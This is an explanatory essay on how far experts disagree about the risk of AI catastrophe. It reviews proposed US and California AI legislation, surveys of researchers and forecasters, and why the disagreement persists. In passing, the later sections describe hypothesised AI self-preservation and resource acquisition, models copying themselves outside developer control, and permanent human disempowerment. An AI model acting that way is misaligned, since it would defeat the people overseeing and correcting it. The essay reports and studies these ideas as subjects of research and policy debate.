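# Expert Disagreement About AI Risk and the Case for Delegating Decisions to Experts

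## What delegating decisions to experts assumes

Governments give many technical decisions to unelected officials. Central banks set interest rates, and medicines agencies decide which drugs may go on sale. The usual defence is that these officials know things that elected politicians do not. Several proposals would extend this practice to artificial intelligence, whose leading researchers disagree about how dangerous it is.

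The proposals have gone furthest in the United States. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three plans before Congress. In all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI models, and the government could block the ones it found dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which amounts to a licensing regime. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by three members of the House, would let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. It also includes emergency powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to its co-sponsor in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

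Somebody has to judge what counts as too dangerous. Among the best-known candidates a government could appoint to do this, some put the chance of an AI catastrophe well under 1 per cent and others above 90 per cent. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A panel drawn from the low end could approve a model that a panel drawn from the high end would never allow.

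This gap need not affect every release decision, though, because the legal threshold may be far below catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted a bill that would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. Two experts who disagree widely about the risk of extinction might well agree that a particular model would help an amateur make a pathogen. Most of the dispute about catastrophe is about loss of control, so they are less likely to agree on that.

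### Reporting, recommending and deciding

An expert body is a group that advises on public decisions or makes them, and whose members are appointed for their knowledge rather than elected. Technocratic delegation means giving such a body power to make or shape binding rules because of its knowledge. Not every expert body has that power, and the objection from disagreement applies more strongly to some than to others.

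The least demanding task to give experts is reporting on the science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the leading example for AI. In it, researchers from universities, think tanks and testing organisations in many countries summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and the risks it brings, and leave the choice of policy to governments. Such a body can manage disagreement by printing rival estimates side by side.

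A body that recommends a decision has to settle on a position. In the autumn of 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened four experts to propose changes to the state's AI safety laws, and in particular ways for companies and the state to ensure that a dangerous model could be shut down. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the resulting proposals, which would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. The governor's office credits the text to a state agency that consulted the four experts, whereas CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* attributes the recommendations to the panel itself. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature turns them into law.

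Few institutions have the power to make binding decisions about AI. In the United States, the White House has so far held it in practice. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in a limited preview at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad release in July 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, examines models, but Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out that this vetting is voluntary and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic work. The White House, in Third Way's phrase, "calls the shots" through executive orders and export controls. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, objects from the libertarian side that this power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. An elected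 president's administration makes these decisions, so they are not technocratic delegation.

Some proposals would come closer to it. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) describes a proposed California initiative to create an AI Safety Commission, an independent state body that could regulate frontier AI companies. If experts filled its seats, it would be a clear case of the third degree. The SAFE AI Act would split authority between CAISI and the Commerce Secretary, a politician. CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as enough to ban fully automated AI research. The decision to block a release would stay with the Secretary.

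The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release but gives it no power to block a release. Once a deadline passes, the developer may release the model even if CAISI has not finished evaluating it.

An expert body's formal power can be a poor guide to its influence. A Secretary who cannot independently check CAISI's test results would probably follow its recommendations most of the time, so CAISI would in effect be making the decisions. An evaluator with a legal mandate but too few staff may have less influence than a report that ministers read.

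All of this concerns a small number of companies, the frontier developers that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators have tried to define this group with measurable thresholds. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, the third of the congressional proposals, covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. Stricter duties begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The strictest begin at $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively, and would apply to roughly five companies. Those companies would have to retain a private verifier licensed by an Under Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary under a single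 line in the bill's definitions, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

### The argument for delegation

Political theorists usually justify unelected bodies in one of two ways, and Fjørtoft (2023), in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, separates them. The first is credible commitment. A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates for a short boom and leave the inflation for later, so it ties its own hands by giving the rate to an independent bank. The second is the quality of decisions: specialised agencies have knowledge that the rest of the political system lacks, and a democracy owes its citizens well-informed decisions. Most arguments for expert control of AI rest on the second. Spelled out, it runs like this:

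1. There is settled knowledge that bears on the decision.
2. People who lack this knowledge can identify who has it.
3. Those who have it will apply it to ends that the public has set.
4. So the public should give them the decision.

"Settled" in the first line requires enough agreement that most competent people, facing the question the body has to answer, would give roughly the same answer or at least choose among a few tolerable ones. It cannot require unanimity, since economists disagree about when to raise interest rates and few people conclude from this that parliaments should set them.

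In the third line, politicians choose the goal and the agency finds the means without letting its own values influence the work. Fjørtoft calls a claim to authority on this basis "technical legitimacy". It assumes that people can identify a common good, that experts know how to bring it about, and that experts keep values out of their work. Few scholars of regulation now believe that facts and values can be separated so cleanly, but agencies still defend themselves in these terms.

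People who say that expert disagreement undermines delegation often mean different things, and a reply to one of them may not answer the others. Some mean that experts have no settled knowledge to apply, which challenges the first premise. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI with an impressive list of signatories. Within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warnings of "scientists and experts" as grounds for global governance. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he presented one side of a deep division as the uniform assessment of experts. A defender of delegation can answer that experts may still agree on narrower matters, such as whether a given model can break into a given computer system, and that a regulator needs to know these things more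 than it needs a probability of doom. This answer is good for some decisions, but it is weaker where the rule itself depends on the probability of doom, as a permanent ban on superintelligence does.

Others object to the second premise. They accept that some of the experts may well be right but deny that anyone outside the field can tell which ones. Fisher and Severini cite research finding that the non-technical public understands little of how AI works and relies on metaphors, folk theories and cues from elites. Most political leaders are in the same position, yet they make the appointments. The selection claim, a stronger version of this objection, is that where experts disagree deeply, whoever appoints the body thereby chooses its conclusions.

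The third premise fails if the experts serve ends of their own. The familiar way this happens is capture, in which a body comes to serve one interest or camp instead of the public that set it up. Fjørtoft focuses on a less obvious way that requires no bad faith. Scientists who test a food additive must decide how much evidence is enough to call it safe. A strict threshold keeps some harmless additives off the market, a lax one lets some harmful ones through, and no amount of data can show which mistake is worse. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. Fjørtoft concludes that a body needs more democratic input as its findings become less certain and its errors more serious. His test case is the central bank, but the judgment that an AI model is safe to release is unusually uncertain, and errors in it are unusually serious. He does not think this rules out delegation. *Borders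 of Technocracy* (2023), his dissertation, rejects the view that technical legitimacy is never appropriate and asks where its limits lie.

The argument's final step, from knowing best to having the right to rule, can be challenged even if everything before it is true. The philosopher David Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. The objection doesn't depend on disagreement among experts, since it would also apply to a unanimous panel.

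The other justification, credible commitment, deserves more attention in debates about AI than it gets. An administration that wants its national companies to win a technological race has a motive to approve a risky model, much as a government has a motive to cut interest rates before an election. That alone could justify an independent regulator, even if its members disagreed about the risk of extinction. But central banks make delegation work with an inflation target that anyone can check, and AI safety has no equivalent. A numerical threshold like the one in Anthropic's draft only partly fills the gap, because someone still has to forecast whether a model that has harmed no one yet is about to cross it.

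### The main camps

Experts on AI risk fall into loose camps whose members share a broad view of the danger and tend to reach the same policy conclusions. Much of the disagreement between camps is about alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, even when nobody is supervising it.

The most pessimistic camp expects loss of control by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has long argued that nobody has shown such a system can be controlled. People who hold these views think an expert body that licenses models one at a time is the wrong approach,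 and some legislators agree. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar as writing, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill for such a ban.

A second camp thinks the risk is real but manageable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that he believes "it is possible to build AI safely" and that his company would stop if it came to think otherwise. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and asked instead for risk assessments before training, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block unsafe models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. All of these measures need experts to run them, so this camp has the most use for an expert body.

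Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI are harder to place. On the same day, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*). They are building the technology, which puts them with Amodei, but that statement would fit in the first camp's literature.

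The third camp considers catastrophe unlikely, or sees talk of it as a distraction from the harms AI already causes. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, with people still in control. They would rather make institutions resilient than restrict who may build models. Fisher and Severini cite two other positions that fit this camp only loosely. The investor Marc Andreessen has described those who warn of disaster as either naive or out to profit from rules that shut out new competitors. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, prominent critics of the AI industry, see the optimism of people like Andreessen as a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism. If a government appointed all of these sceptics to one panel, they would agree about extinction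 but disagree about nearly every rule for AI companies.

Fisher and Severini instead separate "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, from "skeptics", who doubt it. This division puts Yudkowsky and Amodei on the same side. Fisher and Severini argue that the split owes more to beliefs about history and technological change than to technical knowledge. Remarks by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and signed the 2023 statement, support their argument. He has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

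## How far AI experts disagree about catastrophe

Statements by Hinton, Yudkowsky and Amodei show how far apart prominent people are, but they give little indication of how opinion divides among the thousands of others whom a government might reasonably call experts. Several research groups have surveyed this wider group since 2016. Depending on the survey, the headline figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe is well under 1 per cent, about 10 per cent or above 20 per cent. Much of that variation reflects real disagreement, and the rest comes from differences in who answered, what counted as a catastrophe, and how far ahead respondents had to look.

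### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the longest survey series. Katja Grace led all four waves, which she lists in AI Impacts' *FAQ* as 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She and her colleagues survey people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. About 700 people from two venues took part in 2022, and 2,778 from six venues took part in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) calls the 2023 survey the largest of its kind.

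Respondents saw one of several questions about extinction. In the most quoted version, they gave a probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This version has no end date, and it also covers a world in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The 1,321 people who answered it in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that reused the question. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

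AI Impacts collected the fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The researchers sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. On the same question, the median rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 answers were 10 per cent or higher, and 26 per cent were 25 per cent or higher.

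The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents raise their answers by one step.

The spread matters more for anyone who has to appoint a panel. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for the 2024 wave as 1, 10 and 25 per cent. So a quarter of these researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent or lower, and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or higher. Two respondents drawn at random would have about a one in eight chance of including one from each group.

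The same researchers disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one, Portfolio reports. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5 to 9 per cent between the last two waves. Opinion may have moved further since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the contrast is weak evidence of a trend.

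The 2024 respondents agreed more about safety research, which 72 per cent wanted to expand. They also worried more about other harms than about catastrophe. Over the next thirty years, the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, was a substantial or extreme concern for 83 per cent of them, large-scale manipulation of public opinion for 77 per cent, and powerful AI with badly set goals for 46 per cent. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent of whom named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. A researcher can think there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster in the indefinite future and still worry more about the next election.

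### Forecasters and AI specialists

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, but few have a record of forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought specialists in AI and other risks together with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in contests to predict events over the next few months or years. The participants read background material, argued in teams and could earn money by persuading each other.

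The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent. For extinction by 2030, their estimates differed by a factor of 200, though both were tiny.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also includes specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on the survey wave of May and June 2026. It defined catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, which today would be about 800 million people. The panel answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical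 tasks.

| Who answered, and about what | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters (2022): human extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI specialists (2022): human extinction from AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel experts (2026): AI kills over 10% of people, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Same experts: AI kills over 10% of people, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

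These figures are all medians. The last two rows differ by a factor of five for both 2050 and 2100, so much of the disagreement about danger could be disagreement about how soon AI will become very capable. But the pace of progress does not explain everything. The panel's slow-progress figure for 2100 is lower than the tournament specialists' figure for extinction, even though killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower threshold. Most likely, the Institute recruited different people, or the 2022 specialists had faster progress in mind.

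Estimates varied far more within each group than between the groups. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the tournament's question about 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the 29 AI specialists gave estimates spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones.

Ratios like 100 billion overstate the practical disagreement. Nobody has experience distinguishing a one in a million risk from a one in a trillion risk, and a regulator would presumably treat them alike. The specialists' spread is smaller as a ratio, but it covers nearly every response a regulator could choose, from routine monitoring to an outright ban.

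Experts in the tournament had time to hear each other's reasons and were paid to do so, but their views barely moved closer together. In a later project, sceptics and worried experts worked together to try to find out why.

### A panel designed to find agreement

The Delphi method is an older way of looking for agreement. Experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the organisers show everyone the others' answers and reasons, and participants may revise their own answers. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior participant. Repeating the questions should remove disagreement caused by misread definitions, so any that remains is more likely to be real.

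*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. To qualify, experts needed either two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI laboratory or a policy institute, or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

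For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Dangerous capabilities, meaning AI that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, ranked highest at 21.5 per cent. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21 per cent, and the concentration of power at 18 per cent. If companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and none fell below 5 per cent.

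These percentages are much higher than those from the forecasting tournament, mainly because catastrophe was defined more broadly. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. None of these is close to extinction. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. Reported cybercrime losses in the United States reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to an FBI figure cited by the Forecasting Research Institute. An expert who added up five years of losses at that rate would get more than $100 billion, although much of that crime would happen without AI.

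The outcomes covered by the definition are also not equally serious. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two experts could therefore both put the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent while one was thinking of a very expensive computer virus and the other of the end of democracy.

Adding the probabilities of the 18 risks also doesn't show that a catastrophe is almost certain. The experts never estimated the chance that at least one would happen, and the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped a terrorist make a pathogen could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon.

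Saeri and colleagues report that the experts on their panel differed sharply on how many points to give to the catastrophic level. The experts disagreed more about risks without historical precedent, such as misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. The figure of 21.5 per cent is thus an average of very different opinions, and since a few high answers can raise an average, the typical expert may well have given less. For their questions about who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them, Saeri and colleagues set a demanding test of consensus, which required at least 90 per cent of the answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to be exactly on it. Many answers passed, but the severity ratings were not put to such a test.

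The experts also differed on which risks worried them most. When each named three, no risk appeared on more than 27 per cent of the lists.

### How the question changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows most clearly how much estimates depend on the definition of catastrophe, because the same experts forecast two outcomes in the same weeks. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1 per cent with slow AI progress and 5 per cent with rapid progress.

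The gap between specialists and superforecasters also closed, and even reversed, on the smaller event. Superforecasters put its probability at 70 per cent, eight points above the specialists, while the public said 35 per cent. So the two groups may disagree less about whether AI will do serious harm than about whether that harm could grow to threaten everyone. That would help a regulator whose legal threshold is closer to 50 deaths than to extinction.

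Differences in definition probably don't explain all of the gap between the surveys. The Institute's panel thought that the smaller event, if it ever happened, had a one in four chance of coming by 2031. Combined with the 62 per cent, this implies a chance of roughly 15 per cent by 2031. The Delphi experts put the risk from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5 per cent, over a slightly shorter period and with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. The comparison is rough, because it sets the product of two medians against a mean, and because the Delphi definition included political harms that the Institute's left out. Even so, the Delphi panel looks more pessimistic than the Institute's.

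Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In an experiment linked to the 2022 tournament, members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 per cent. Those who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median of 1 in 30 million. Experts may be less suggestible, but the wording of a question can change their answers a lot too. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two outcomes sound nearly the same, and according to Portfolio the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

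Smaller changes of wording have had little effect on answers to the extinction question. In 2024 the pooled mean for the three versions was 18.2 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent for the general version. In 2023 between about a third and a half of respondents gave more than a 10 per cent chance on each of four questions, according to an AI Impacts post that DailyAI reproduced. Critics doubt that this consistency proves much, because every version invited people to think about the end of humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing is at fault, and reports the wider complaint that speculation about extinction distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

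Estimates also depend on what respondents assume governments will do. Some of the Institute's forecasters gave low figures because they expected a smaller disaster to frighten governments into acting before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Such a low estimate is partly a prediction of regulation, so it would be a mistake for an official to use it as a reason not to regulate. The Delphi study partly avoided this problem by asking about two levels of precaution. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5 per cent at the lower level and 12 per cent at the higher. But the organisers kept the description of the precautions short, and they accept that different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

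### Who counts as an expert

About 10 per cent of the people invited to the 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey replied. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, gave the 2023 figure as 15 per cent. She suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had not bothered to open the survey, although she credited the organisers with trying to limit this bias.

About 760 people in the 2024 wave gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment. They were half of those who answered the question but only about 4 per cent of everyone invited. Some of the others would presumably have given at least 10 per cent too, but with such a low response rate, the survey alone cannot show how many.

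The bias could also run in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts also thinks its sample has too few people from frontier developers, because these companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from. The people closest to the most capable systems are therefore probably the hardest to survey, and it is unclear whether including more of them would raise or lower the average.

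Palisade Research, a non-profit group that warns about AI risk, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, says that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for two of the companies, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. The interviews don't show how common these views are among AI experts, because Palisade found the participants through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented.

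Estimates are higher in surveys of people who already care about the subject. Fifty-nine attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on such risks, gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the talks and gave a mean of 50.5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the researchers' 16.2 per cent partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and the two years between the surveys.

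The Delphi panel has some of the same weakness. The organisers invited 826 experts directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues accept that these volunteers may be more worried than most experts. Panel members rated only risks in their own specialism, which may push estimates up further, since people who spend years studying bioweapons usually do so because they think bioweapons are dangerous. But it also means that the people who know most about a risk judge it, as governments normally want.

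The median estimate of the risk this century ranges from 0.38 per cent to 25 per cent, depending on whether superforecasters or risk specialists count as the experts. Part of that range comes from different years and definitions, but the choice of group clearly matters. Readers can also miss which group a figure comes from. Saeri and colleagues, introducing their own study, write that "forecasters" in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3 per cent. That was the AI specialists' median. The people recruited for their forecasting skill gave a figure eight times lower.

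### The record of past forecasts

Nobody can choose between the groups by checking whose forecasts of extinction came true, but earlier forecasts of AI progress can at least be compared with later ones. The AI Impacts surveys are the longest record. Their date for an even chance that machines will outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 wave, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The date moved twelve years closer in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 waves, a period that AI Impacts called eventful.

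If forecasters make good use of what they know, new information should push their estimates later about as often as earlier. All three revisions moved the estimates earlier, which suggests that machine-learning researchers had been underestimating the pace of progress, although three revisions are not many and the samples changed from wave to wave. Forecasts for full automation of work also moved earlier. According to DailyAI, the 2023 forecast was 2116, 48 years earlier than the 2022 forecast. The 2024 forecast was another 18 years earlier.

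The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also predicted how much AI will progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. According to Portfolio, the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of working hours in the United States by 2030, while the public expects 10 per cent. However, the experts predict much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. If the companies are right, the panel's risk estimates for the rapid future, which are five times higher for this century, are the relevant ones.

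Past accuracy has not settled the argument about catastrophe. The Institute later checked the tournament participants' short-term predictions and found no meaningful relationship between how accurate an expert had been and how likely that expert thought a long-term disaster was. Worried and sceptical experts had made very similar predictions about the near future. They disagreed about what happens after that, for which there are no results yet.

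### How many experts see no risk

Advocates of regulation often say that almost no expert puts the risk at zero, which is roughly right for machine-learning researchers. The lower quartile in the 2024 AI Impacts wave was 1 per cent, so at least three-quarters of respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or more. But the question had no time limit, it covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and nine in ten of the people invited did not reply.

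The claim is weaker for superforecasters. Some of them entered exactly zero for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and others gave figures so close to zero that the difference hardly matters. The Delphi study doesn't show whether any of its panelists gave zero, because Saeri and colleagues published averages, which can be well above zero even when some panelists see no risk.

None of these groups had an estimate that most of its members shared, and discussion brought them little closer to one. The tournament's superforecasters gave the lowest median for this century, about a 1 in 260 chance that AI will cause human extinction.

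## What the disagreement is about and why it persists

Two experts may give very different estimates of the risk from AI because they lack evidence that would settle the question, rely on different background assumptions, care about different things, or mean different things by the same words. More research helps a lot with some of these and hardly at all with others.

The simplest kind of disagreement comes from missing evidence. Nobody knows yet whether the models of 2028 will be able to copy themselves onto computers outside their developer's control, but testers can check once those models exist. Research reduces this kind of disagreement as long as both sides agree beforehand on what result would count as evidence.

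Clear definitions can settle a dispute about words without new research. For example, someone who expects AI to permanently take power from people but leave them alive would report a high risk in the AI Impacts survey, which counts permanent disempowerment, and a low risk in a survey that asks only about extinction.

Differences in values matter more for the choice of rules than for the estimate of risk. Two people may both put the risk at 2 per cent, but one may accept it for faster medical progress while the other refuses. Research might lower the risk to a level that both accept. Otherwise they have to bargain or vote.

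Background assumptions are the hardest to shift. They include beliefs about how quickly the world usually changes and how far to trust a long theoretical argument that nobody has checked against real cases. People interpret evidence in light of these assumptions, so two people who hold different ones can draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

In a 1985 paper, *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that people who argue productively share many beliefs and accept the same ways of settling a question. Without this common ground, as in disputes over abortion and affirmative action, argument can't settle the matter, even if both sides are well informed, consistent, careful and fair-minded. A disagreement about AI is deep in this sense if it persists because the parties differ on what counts as evidence or on background assumptions, and not only on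 facts.

Disagreements are easier to resolve under ordinary uncertainty. If one forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and another gives 60 per cent, both know what will settle the matter, and each would probably adjust on hearing the other's figure. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two perfectly rational people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be identical. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* sets out the result and warns that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. Different priors are the mathematical counterpart of different background assumptions. If experts have compared their estimates and reasons at length and still differ by a factor of 100, different priors are a likely explanation.

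### Facts, forecasts and values

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to measure how much each source contributes to the disagreement. They used what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models broke each guest's argument into separate claims and sorted these into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. For existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, the models then compared each optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs.

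The models also looked for the root of each dispute, meaning a point of disagreement that doesn't merely follow from another one.

| Type of claim | Share of all claims in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about how AI works or what will happen, and only about a ninth were about values. This is fairly good news for defenders of delegation, because a panel of scientists has no special authority over values. Koçak and colleagues expect forecasts to converge as evidence accumulates, and they expect research and critical tests to narrow the causal disputes.

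The five categories may make the dispute look easier to resolve than it is, though. None of them covers disagreement about what counts as evidence. For example, experts may disagree about whether humanity's record of coping with new technologies is evidence about superintelligence. This would count as a dispute over a fact or a cause, but no laboratory experiment can settle it. A causal claim may also be testable only on systems that do not exist yet.

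The method has other weaknesses. One host chose all the guests, and people may not say everything they think on a podcast. Speakers left about 43 per cent of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them and may have missed some. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover the later sorting of disagreements. The method can at least pick up disputes about values. In arguments about AI companions, value judgements made up about a third of the disagreements, although the sample was too small for Koçak and colleagues to be confident that this was more than chance.

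### How hard alignment is

Loss of control dominates the pessimistic arguments in Koçak and colleagues' collection. Whether it is likely depends mostly on how hard alignment is, and that breaks down into four smaller questions:

1. Will advanced AI systems pursue goals of their own?
2. Would testing reveal it?
3. Could people correct the system in time?
4. Would developers act on the warnings?

The most pessimistic experts answer yes to the question about goals and no to the other three. Someone more hopeful can disagree with them on any of the four, but a reassuring answer about testing means little unless the answer about developers is also reassuring, since a test prevents nothing if the company ignores the result.

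Pessimists usually base their claims about AI goals on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any aim gives a capable system reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources. Yudkowsky, Soares and Yampolskiy all accept this conclusion. Some of the optimists on the podcast replied that engineers design AI systems, whereas evolution gave animals their drives, so there is no reason to expect an urge to survive or dominate. Ordinary researchers are also divided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which 37 per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, and 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs.

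Experiments on existing models are relevant to this question, but the two sides disagree about how far the results would apply to much more capable systems.

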